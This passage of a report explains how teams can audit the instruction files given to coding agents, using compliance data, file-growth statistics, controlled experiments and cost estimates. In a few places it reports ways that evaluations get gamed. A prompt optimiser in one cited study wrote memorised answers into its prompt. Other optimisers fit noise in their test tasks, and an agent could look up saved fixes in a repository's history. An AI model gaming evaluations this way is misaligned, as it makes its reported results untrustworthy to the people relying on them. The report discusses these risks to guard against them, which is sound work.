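| Stage | Instructions | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates extracted by a language model | 14,902 | 100% |
| Stated directly and asking for a concrete action | 8,726 | 58.6% |
| Also visible in the files a commit changes | 6,552 | 44.0% |
| Turned into an accepted script | 4,123 | 27.7% |
| Matched with at least one relevant commit | 2,053 | 13.8% |

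"Run the linter" is clear and concrete, but the finished files don't show whether the agent did it. Instructions about process were therefore excluded more often than instructions about code.

Agents followed 54.4% of the 2,053 remaining instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and 8.3% in some but not all. This split is partly due to small samples, because half of the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and an instruction with one commit can only score 0% or 100%. But small samples can't explain all of it. Among instructions with at least five relevant commits, agents still followed 86.2% either in every commit or in none. If agents followed every instruction 60% of the time, that would be true of only about 9% of instructions with five commits (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵).

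Faulty scripts may explain some of the rest. For each instruction, a language model wrote ten scripts and ten pairs of test commits. Voria and colleagues accepted a script if it passed at least two of the tests and another script mostly agreed with it. One of the researchers checked 94 accepted scripts by hand and found that only 67 (71.3%) did what the instruction required. The most common fault was treating an example in the file as the rule. Such a script can fail every commit, which makes it look as if agents never follow the instruction. Many scripts also return "yes" when they find nothing relevant, which makes it look as if agents always follow other instructions.

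Even a correct script measures only compliance, and the study doesn't compare runs with and without the instruction. A line that agents always follow may therefore be useful, unnecessary or harmful. Lines that agents never follow are easier to act on. The team can enforce the rule with a hook if it matters, and can probably delete the line if it doesn't.

### Why files keep growing

Chakrabarti traced 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 GitHub projects and found that the number of instructions in a file rose by an average of 226% over its lifetime. The median file grew by only about 19%, so a minority of fast-growing files must account for much of the average increase. Among projects with more than one version of a file, 64.3% ended with more instructions than they started with and 26.6% ended with fewer.

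Developers rarely removed instructions one at a time. Commits that cut at least three-quarters of a file accounted for 67.2% of all removals. Chakrabarti followed 52 files through such a rewrite. The median file shrank by 73.1% and then started growing again.

Outside these rewrites, an instruction became less likely to be deleted as it aged. In Chakrabarti's model, the chance that a developer deletes an instruction of age *a* is roughly

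h(a) = 0.072 × e^(−0.222a)

where *a* is the number of commits to the file since someone added the line. The chance is 5.8% at the first commit and 0.8% at the tenth, and it halves about every three commits. Multiplying the chances of surviving each commit gives a 74.5% chance that nobody ever deletes the line, except in a mass rewrite.

Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they added a line and then don't dare to remove it. This fits the finding that developers deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. The same pattern could arise if weak instructions were deleted early and only strong ones survived. Chakrabarti tested a model of this, and it fitted much worse under the main estimation method. Under a second method the gap was small, with scores of 0.66 for forgetting and 0.54 for early deletion, where 1 is a perfect fit. Forgetting is better supported,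 but the evidence doesn't rule out early deletion.

Either way, the pattern helps a harmful line survive. Because the regression is silent, nobody has a reason to delete the line that causes it, and after a few months nobody remembers whether the line ever solved a problem.

Few files record the reasons for their instructions. A search for phrases such as "because" and "so that" found one in only 0.9% of instructions. The true share with a reason is probably higher, since Zarzycki's census of popular projects found a reason for about a quarter of directives. Files that had ever contained such a phrase were 33% less likely to go through a mass rewrite, though this may be because their owners are more careful in general.

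Chakrabarti tested whether recorded reasons help by using tasks with hidden requirements, such as a certain number of sentences. One model maintained a prompt and another wrote responses from it. After each round, the maintainer received only vague complaints, such as "the response has the wrong number of sentences". In one condition, the maintainer could attach a comment to each instruction, describing the failure that prompted it and guessing at the requirement. Later maintainers could read the comments, but the model writing the responses never saw them.

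After 51 rounds, prompts without comments were 211.3% longer than the reference prompts, while prompts with comments were 1.4% longer. Responses to both met 44.0% of the hidden requirements, so the comments kept the prompts short without improving the responses. The reference prompts had two or three instructions each, far fewer than a file with 39. In a shorter version of the test, comments from unrelated tasks also kept prompts short, but the responses then met 5.1 points fewer requirements. Any comment may encourage a maintainer to delete lines, but a relevant comment seems necessary for choosing which lines to delete.

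Chakrabarti then tried the method on files from 11 real projects, with comments that a model reconstructed from each project's history. Two other models judged how well an agent met the requirements of real tasks:

| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Before any pruning | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the developers' own rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by a model without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
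| Pruned by a model with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

Chakrabarti reports a 17.7% relative improvement over the other pruned files, but the gain over the unpruned file was 2.1 points, in a single run on 11 projects. The more useful warning for an audit is that a model pruning without recorded reasons removed only about seven instructions per file, and the share of requirements the agent met then fell by 4.5 points.

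A team can start recording reasons with little effort. Anthropic suggests adding a line when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, and the person who adds it can name the mistake in the commit message. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving each instruction an owner, a reason, the failure it should prevent, an event that triggers a review and a condition for deleting it. That is a lot to record for a simple instruction, such as one about indentation, but the reason alone would save much work later, because proving by experiment that a line is safe to delete can take an impractical number of runs.

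### Auditing a ten-line file

Suppose the web shop's instruction file has grown to ten lines:

```
1.  Run the tests with `make test`; plain `pytest` skips the database setup.
2.  Payment code lives in `services/billing/`.
3.  Use `print()` for progress messages.
4.  Follow the existing code style.
5.  Handle edge cases.
6.  Indent with four spaces and keep lines under 100 characters.
7.  Do not refactor unrelated code.
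8.  Clean up any messy code you come across.
9.  To add a shipping company, register it in `carriers.py`, then add its rates.
10. Never edit anything under `generated/`.
```

After someone wrote the configuration file, the team moved the payment code to `services/payments/`, switched from `print()` to a logging library and set up a formatter that runs on every commit.

| Line | Label | What the reader finds | Next step |
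|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Directive | Correct, and hard to guess from the code | Keep |
| 2 | Fact | The folder has moved | Correct or delete |
| 3 | Fact worded as a directive | The code now uses logging | Delete |
| 4 | Directive | The agent can see the style for itself | Test |
| 5 | Directive | Vague, with no recorded reason | Test |
| 6 | Directive | The formatter already does this | Delete |
| 7 | Prohibition | Contradicts line 8 | Keep, if the team prefers small changes |
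| 8 | Directive | Contradicts line 7 | Delete, if the team prefers small changes |
| 9 | Directive | Only matters for one kind of task | Move to a skill |
| 10 | Prohibition | A hook could block these edits | Add a hook |

Line 3 also conflicts with line 4, but only a reader who knows the code would notice. A program that compares the lines with each other would find nothing wrong.

Reading is enough to deal with all ten lines except 4 and 5, though the team has to make one decision about clean-ups. Lines 4 and 5 are still current and apply to almost every task, and a formatter can't fully replace either of them. They are also the lines most like the directives that did badly in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

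### Why labels alone raise false alarms

Zhang and colleagues advise teams to audit their directives and to prefer prohibitions. Their own results show how many harmless lines this would flag. Of the 18 instructions in their leave-one-out test, 13 were directives and 5 were prohibitions:

| Label | Harmful | No measurable effect | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Prohibition | 0 | 2 | 3 |

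Flagging every directive would have caught all four lines that looked harmful, but also nine that made no measurable difference, a false-alarm rate of 69%. A directive had a 31% chance of looking harmful, compared with 22% for a line picked at random from the file, so knowing that a line is a directive helps a little.

Even that small advantage is uncertain, because none of the four harmful results was statistically significant and the label might do worse on a new set of instructions.

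Flagging every directive in a real file would probably raise more false alarms than it did in the experiment, which left out project-specific directives like the one about `make test`. The label works better together with the other questions. A general directive that has no recorded reason and covers something the agent can see for itself deserves much more suspicion than one that names a command.

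The label can also miss a bad prohibition, such as Claude Code's old ban on long comments.

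## What controlled runs can detect

After a read-through of the web shop's ten-line file, two lines still seemed like they might be lowering the agent's success rate, "Follow the existing code style" and "Handle edge cases". To find out whether they are, the team has to run the agent on the same tasks with and without them. Many teams could afford a good test that detects a loss of a few points on borderline tasks, but no affordable test can check every way the lines might combine.

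### Setting up a fair comparison

The instruction file should be the only difference between the runs, so the team uses the same model, reasoning setting, harness version and tools for each one, and turns off automatic updates. The runs also need a clean account, so that Claude Code doesn't load anyone's personal instruction file.

Giampieri's tool, Cortex, is a good model for the rest, although it tests only skills and file-specific rules, not the lines of CLAUDE.md. It alternates between the two versions so that a slow hour or a change to the hosted model affects both. Cortex repeats the whole comparison if the harness version changes partway or if a problem such as a login error prevents even one attempt from running properly. It counts a timeout as a failure unless the machine was overloaded.

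The tasks should come from the project's own history. Each one needs the code from before a fix, the original request and a hidden test. Cortex keeps the developer's exact words, because a tidied-up request may contain hints that nobody had at the time. It also checks that the test fails on the broken code, passes on the fixed code, and still passes without the fix's changes to test code. The last check is needed because developers often write a new test along with a fix, and an agent would otherwise have to write the same one to pass.

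The agent must not be able to look up the answer. Cortex hides its folder of saved fixes but leaves the repository's history, where an agent could still find them. Exporting the old code without its history avoids this.

### Choosing tasks and repeating runs

Most past tasks will be too easy or too hard to show an effect. The team can screen them with the current file in place, using the method of Zhang and colleagues, who ran each of 500 tasks three times and kept 58. At that rate, a team would need about 520 candidates and 1,550 runs to find 60 suitable tasks. Few projects have 520 usable fixes, so a lack of tasks may limit the audit more than a lack of money. The team also has to repeat the screening for each agent, since *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* found that borderline tasks differ between agents.

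The screening runs shouldn't count as results for the current file. A task that the agent solves 90% of the time gets through the screening only if the agent fails it at least once, which has a 27% chance of happening. The agent will probably do better on that task next time, whatever the file contains, so the team should rerun the current file alongside the new version.

Some easy tasks are worth keeping too, because a new instruction can break something that always worked. Zhang and colleagues report that the tasks their agent always solved had the same result in every condition, so a small group is probably enough. With 20 easy tasks and three attempts at each, a problem that affects 5% of attempts has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

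For each task, the team subtracts the share of attempts solved without the instruction from the share solved with it. The average of these differences is the estimated effect, and its typical error is

SE = √[(τ² + 2σ²/k) / T]

Here T is the number of tasks and k is the number of attempts at each task with each file. σ² is the variance of a single attempt, which is 0.25 for a task the agent solves half the time, and τ measures how much the instruction's true effect varies between tasks. More attempts per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. If the team can do 180 runs per file, 180 tasks with one attempt each are better than 60 tasks with three. Repeats are mainly useful when the team has run out of tasks.

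McNemar's test no longer fits when each task is attempted three times, because attempts at the same task are not independent. Giampieri uses a permutation test instead. It shuffles the labels "with" and "without" among the attempts at each task 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the observed one. Giampieri also measured one unchanged set of instructions twice, and the results differed by 3.3 points (95% interval 0.0 to 7.3). A team can do the same to see how much its own results vary when the instructions stay the same.

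The team should record cost, steps, files opened and files changed as well as success. These measurements help the team judge whether an effect is real. If removing "Identify and read existing test files" doesn't change how often the agent opens test files, a change in its success rate is probably chance. If "Handle edge cases" makes patches longer and the longer patches fail, the harm is much more likely to be real. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends recording which revision of the instruction file each run used.

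### Which versions of the file to compare

The main designs differ in what they measure and what they miss. For a file of 20 instructions:

| Design | Versions of the file | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file against none | 2 | The total effect of the file | A harmful line offset by a helpful one |
| Leave-one-out | 21 | What each line adds to the other 19 | Lines that duplicate each other's effect |
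| Add-one | 21 | What each line does alone | Any effect that depends on other lines |
| Removal in blocks | 6, then 4 more | What each group of lines does together | Lines that cancel out within a block |
| Randomised on/off | 24 | Each line's average effect across many files | May mistake a combined effect for the effect of one line |

Anthropic found its harmful length limit by removing lines from the system prompt, as in a leave-one-out test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests grouping instructions by category when removing them in blocks. One version of the file might keep only the build and test commands, and another only the rules that prevent particular failures. Because similar lines are in the same block, removing it also shows the combined effect of two overlapping lines.

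In the on/off design, every run helps to estimate the effect of every instruction. Suppose a file has three instructions, A, B and C, and the team tests four versions, containing only A, only B, only C, and all three. To estimate the effect of A, the team subtracts the average success rate of the two versions without A from that of the two with A. B and C each appear in one version of each pair, so their separate effects cancel out. The team can estimate the effects of B and C in the same way from the same four versions.

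Instruction A can appear to cause a drop in performance that comes from combining B and C. If B and C conflict, the version with all three instructions does badly. This lowers the average for the versions with A, but not for those without it, because neither of those contains both B and C.

For 20 instructions, the team can use a Plackett–Burman design, which two statisticians published in 1946. With 24 versions, it can test up to 23 instructions. Each instruction is present in 12 versions, and each pair is present together in six. The analysis is a regression:

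success rate = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₂₀x₂₀ + error

where xᵢ is 1 if the version contains instruction i and 0 if it doesn't, and βᵢ is that instruction's estimated effect. Chang and Li (2026), in *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications*, explain that when the number of versions is a power of two, such as 8 or 16, any two effects are either completely separate or impossible to tell apart. With 24 versions, the effect of a pair instead spreads thinly over the estimates for several other instructions. This does little harm if such effects are small, but the five pairs that Zhang and colleagues tested are too few and too noisy to show whether they are. Adding 24 mirror-image versions, with every instruction switched from on to off or the reverse, removes the effects of pairs from the single-line estimates but doubles the cost.

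Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, applied a related design to prompts for school maths problems. They had 15 components, such as worked examples and a request to check the answer, and put three in each prompt. They tested 21 of the 455 possible prompts. Each component appeared in about four prompts, but each pair appeared together in fewer than one on average, so an experiment this small relies on the assumption that only a few components matter. They tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, without an agent's tools, so their design is more useful than their results for studying instruction files.

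### Why a complete audit is impossible

Chakrabarti points out that testing instructions one at a time can make two useful lines both look removable. Suppose the web shop's file contains "Make minimal, targeted changes" and "Do not refactor unrelated code", and either one is enough to keep the agent from rewriting too much. The agent solves 40 of 60 tasks with both lines or with either one alone, but only 34 with neither. A leave-one-out test shows no loss from removing either line, so a team that trusts it would delete both, and the agent would solve six fewer tasks.

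Harmful lines can go undetected in the same way. If "Handle edge cases" and "Make the code robust to bad input" each cause the same six tasks to fail, those tasks will keep failing until both lines are removed.

The same problem can arise with three or more lines, so the team can't be sure without testing every combination. Each line can be present or absent, which gives 2ⁿ versions for *n* lines. A file of 20 instructions has 1,048,576 versions, and Chakrabarti's median file, with 39 instructions, has about 550 billion.

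This is the worst case. Under the modest assumption that effects depend only on single lines and pairs of lines, 211 versions are enough for 20 instructions (one baseline, 20 single effects and 190 pairs). The on/off design can also reveal the redundant pair. With "Make minimal, targeted changes", the agent always solves 40 tasks. Without it, the agent solves 40 if the other line is present and 34 if it isn't, for an average of 37. The regression estimate of the line's benefit is therefore three tasks, whereas the leave-one-out test showed no benefit.

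Deleting lines one after another is a simpler protection. Cortex removes an item before it tests the next one, so the second of two redundant lines is tested without the first, and the test can show its value. Which line survives depends on the order of deletion. Small losses can also add up unnoticed, because ten deletions that each lower the score by one point would all look harmless in a noisy test. The team should therefore compare the final file with the original.

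### The cost for a file of 20 instructions

Suppose the team has 60 borderline tasks, each of which the agent solves about half the time, and runs each one three times. Testing one version of the file then takes 180 runs. A leave-one-out test needs the full file and 20 shortened versions, which comes to 21 × 180 = 3,780 runs.

Removing lines in blocks takes fewer runs than the 24-version on/off design, which takes 4,320. Testing the full file and five versions that each lack one block of four lines takes 6 × 180 = 1,080 runs. If one block looks harmful, testing its four lines separately takes another 4 × 180 = 720, for a total of 1,800.

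Zhang and colleagues' total bill works out to about $0.40 per run, although their paper also mentions a price of about $5 per task in each condition. More recently, in *EnvOpt*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 200 office tasks in simulated versions of products like Slack and Gmail. With Claude Opus 5, the tasks cost $236 in total, or $1.18 each. Coding tasks may cost a different amount.

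| Design | Runs | Cost at $0.40 | Cost at $1.18 | Smallest effect it reliably detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file against none | 360 | $140 | $420 | 15 points |
| Removal in blocks | 1,800 | $720 | $2,100 | 15 points |
| Leave-one-out | 3,780 | $1,500 | $4,500 | 15 points |
| On/off, three attempts per task | 4,320 | $1,700 | $5,100 | 4 points |
| On/off, one attempt per task | 1,440 | $580 | $1,700 | 7 points |

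The last column gives the effect on borderline tasks that each design has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level, before any correction for testing many lines. The calculation assumes that an instruction's effect is similar on all the tasks. The on/off design can detect much smaller effects because it compares 2,160 runs with an instruction to 2,160 runs without it, while a leave-one-out test compares 180 with 180. Even with a single attempt per task, the on/off design detects smaller effects than removal in blocks and costs less. Its main risk is still that a large combined effect could distort the estimates.

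Some lines should stay in every version, including the correct test command and anything that keeps the agent's work safe, which leaves fewer lines to vary. A full audit of 2²⁰ versions would take 189 million runs and cost about $75 million at the lower price.

### Confirming the worst-looking line

A team that tests 20 instructions will naturally suspect the one that looks worst, but that line's result probably exaggerates the harm. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this kind of bias. In the simplest case, where none of the candidates has any effect, the best-looking one stands out by an average of

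e × κ(K)

where e is the random error in each candidate's own score and κ(K) is the average of the highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. With 180 runs per version, e is 3.7 points. For 20 instructions κ is 1.87, so removing the worst-looking line would seem to raise the success rate by about 7 points even if every line were harmless.

The same calculation applies to Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Given how many tasks changed outcome between their runs, the most harmful-looking of 18 harmless instructions would typically appear to lower performance by about 11 points. The style instruction appeared to lower it by 14.

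The remedy is to retest the suspected instruction on tasks that were not used to identify it. This requires only two versions of the file, so running each version three times on 60 new tasks takes 360 runs. Because there is only one comparison, the result needs no correction for multiple testing. If the team has no more tasks, rerunning the old ones at least removes the effect of luck in the first runs.

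Reusing tasks to test successive edits creates the same bias more slowly. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, keeping each rewrite that scored better on a fixed set of questions. After 11 to 20 rounds, the score was 13.6 points too high with 16 questions, 7.2 with 64, and 1.7 with 256. They didn't test coding agents, which vary more between runs, so the bias there could be larger.

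### What to do with an inconclusive result

Many results will be inconclusive. In the example, removing a line might raise the success rate on borderline tasks by 4 points, with a 95% interval from a 6-point loss to a 14-point gain. Deleting only lines that are proven harmful would leave nearly the whole file in place, while requiring proof of benefit for every line would empty it. When the result is inconclusive, the decision to keep a line has to depend on its purpose.

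| Purpose of the line | If the result is inconclusive |
|---|---|
| Prevents serious damage that the tests can't detect | Keep it, and add a hook if possible |
| Gives a fact the agent couldn't guess | Keep it while it is true |
| Records a preference, such as a code style | Keep it if the team would accept the largest plausible loss |
| Gives general advice for no recorded reason | Delete it, and restore it if a problem returns |

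"Handle edge cases" belongs in the last row and "Follow the existing code style" in the third. The team should agree on the purpose of each line before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to justify the outcome it prefers.

A safety prohibition can be worth keeping even if it makes the agent fail more tasks. Suppose the file says "Never run migrations on the production database", no hook can enforce it, and the agent does 1,000 tasks a year. In the worst case in the interval, the line lowers the success rate on borderline tasks by 14 points. If 11.6% of the team's tasks are borderline, the overall rate falls by 1.6 points, or 16 more failed tasks a year. At $50 to redo each one, the line costs $800 a year. If it prevents one $20,000 accident every ten years, it saves an average of $2,000 a year, so the team should keep it even in the worst case. Chakrabarti likewise advises excluding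 safety instructions from automatic deletion and having a person approve all other deletions.

Cortex uses a stricter rule that favours keeping existing items. It keeps an item if a task that the agent always solved with the item fails even once in three attempts without it. Suppose an item does nothing and the agent solves each task 95% of the time. Each task then has a 12% chance of triggering the rule, and with eight such tasks Cortex would keep the useless item about two times in three. In Giampieri's test, it kept a useless skill that the agent had never opened, because two tasks happened to go worse without it. The rule protects useful items, but it could also keep a harmful one by chance.

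Requiring strong proof can also lead a team to reject better versions. In Hu and Tang's experiments, accepting a rewrite only if McNemar's test found it significantly better gave up 7 to 12 points of real improvement on one task. If a line has no special purpose and the change is easy to undo, following the best estimate is usually more sensible than waiting for significance.

### Letting a program write the file

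A program can also write new versions of an instruction file, test them and keep the best. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for AGENTS.md files. In each of ten rounds, a language model writes 20 variations, and the program scores them on ten tasks and keeps the best five versions. The final test uses different tasks.

The evolved rules usually made code shorter, but their effect on the success rate depended on the model and the agent. On 100 short programming problems with a simple agent, Qwen-Coder-30B solved 38 with the evolved rules and 17 with none, and GPT-5 mini solved 46 instead of 36. With the open-source agent OpenHands, the rules helped each model solve only one more problem. Over ten repetitions on similar problems, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate was 50.2% with or without the evolved rules, but the rules cut its average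 program from 32.5 lines to 24.3. On 100 SWE-bench Lite tasks, it solved 34 with the evolved rules, 33 with none, and only 19 with a hand-written public rule file. The drop from 33 to 19 is one of the larger ones anyone has linked to a whole instruction file, though it comes from 100 tasks and an old, small model.

Optimisation could itself cause a silent regression. In Jiang and colleagues' scoring, one percentage point of success counts as much as 30 characters of code. The evolved rules cut about 230 characters per program, enough to offset a loss of nearly 8 points. The success rate mostly held steady in their tests, but the scoring did little to prevent a drop.

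The program can also fit noise or memorise its tasks. Hu and Tang tested GEPA, which improves prompts by having a model reflect on failed attempts. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's own scores rose 38.8 points at sorting questions by type, but the real gain on new questions was 19.2. At sorting bank customers' messages, its scores rose 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. With 256 validation questions, the measured and real gains differed by at most 3 points. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), an optimiser wrote memorised answers into the prompt. An instruction file could go wrong in the same way if an optimiser added a line naming the function that contained last month's bug.

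Li and colleagues guard against this in *EnvOpt*, which reorganises the files and tools around an agent for a one-time cost of about $150. The program that makes the changes has no access to how its training tasks are graded, and it receives new tasks at each step. Results on a separate set of tasks determine when to stop, and a third set is used to measure the final result. For Opus 5, the changes cut costs by 68% but raised the success rate by only 1.3 points.

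Giampieri's results also suggest that capable models have less to gain. Rules that Cortex developed with Claude Haiku 4.5 raised that model's success rate by 66.7 points on tasks involving the project's own conventions. The same rules raised Claude Sonnet 5's by 5.6 points, and the interval for that gain includes zero. On a real open-source project, where the agent rarely needed correcting, Cortex found nothing to add. An optimiser therefore seems most useful for a cheaper model or a project with unusual conventions, and any gain it reports needs checking on unused tasks. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

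### What a small team can afford

A team with 20 borderline tasks can compare two versions of its file, with three attempts per task, for about $50 at the lower price. The smallest difference it can reliably detect is 26 points. This comparison can catch a file that badly confuses the agent, but it would usually miss a loss as small as the one from the style instruction.

A few hundred dollars is probably best spent comparing the current file with a version that leaves out all the suspect lines found in the reading stage. With 60 borderline tasks and ten attempts at each with each version, this takes 1,200 runs and costs about $480. It can reliably detect an effect of 8 points on those tasks, which is about one point overall if 11.6% of the team's work is borderline. If the agent does better without the suspect lines, the team can delete them all without knowing which one was responsible.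 If it does worse, at least one was useful, and the team can put them back or test them separately. If the difference is near zero, two lines could still have effects that cancel out.

For about $580, the same team could run the on/off design once per task and get an estimate for every line. At ten minutes per run, this would take 240 hours of machine time, or one day with ten agents working in parallel. Collecting 60 borderline tasks with reliable tests would probably take much longer.

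A cheaper model would save a lot of money. Li and colleagues' 200 office tasks cost $4.83 with Claude Haiku 5.5, and at that rate the same 1,440 runs would cost about $35. But a team that works with Opus 5 would still have to test suspect instructions on that model. Cortex retests every item after a model change, and when Giampieri switched from Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 5, it marked two of four previously useful items as removable.
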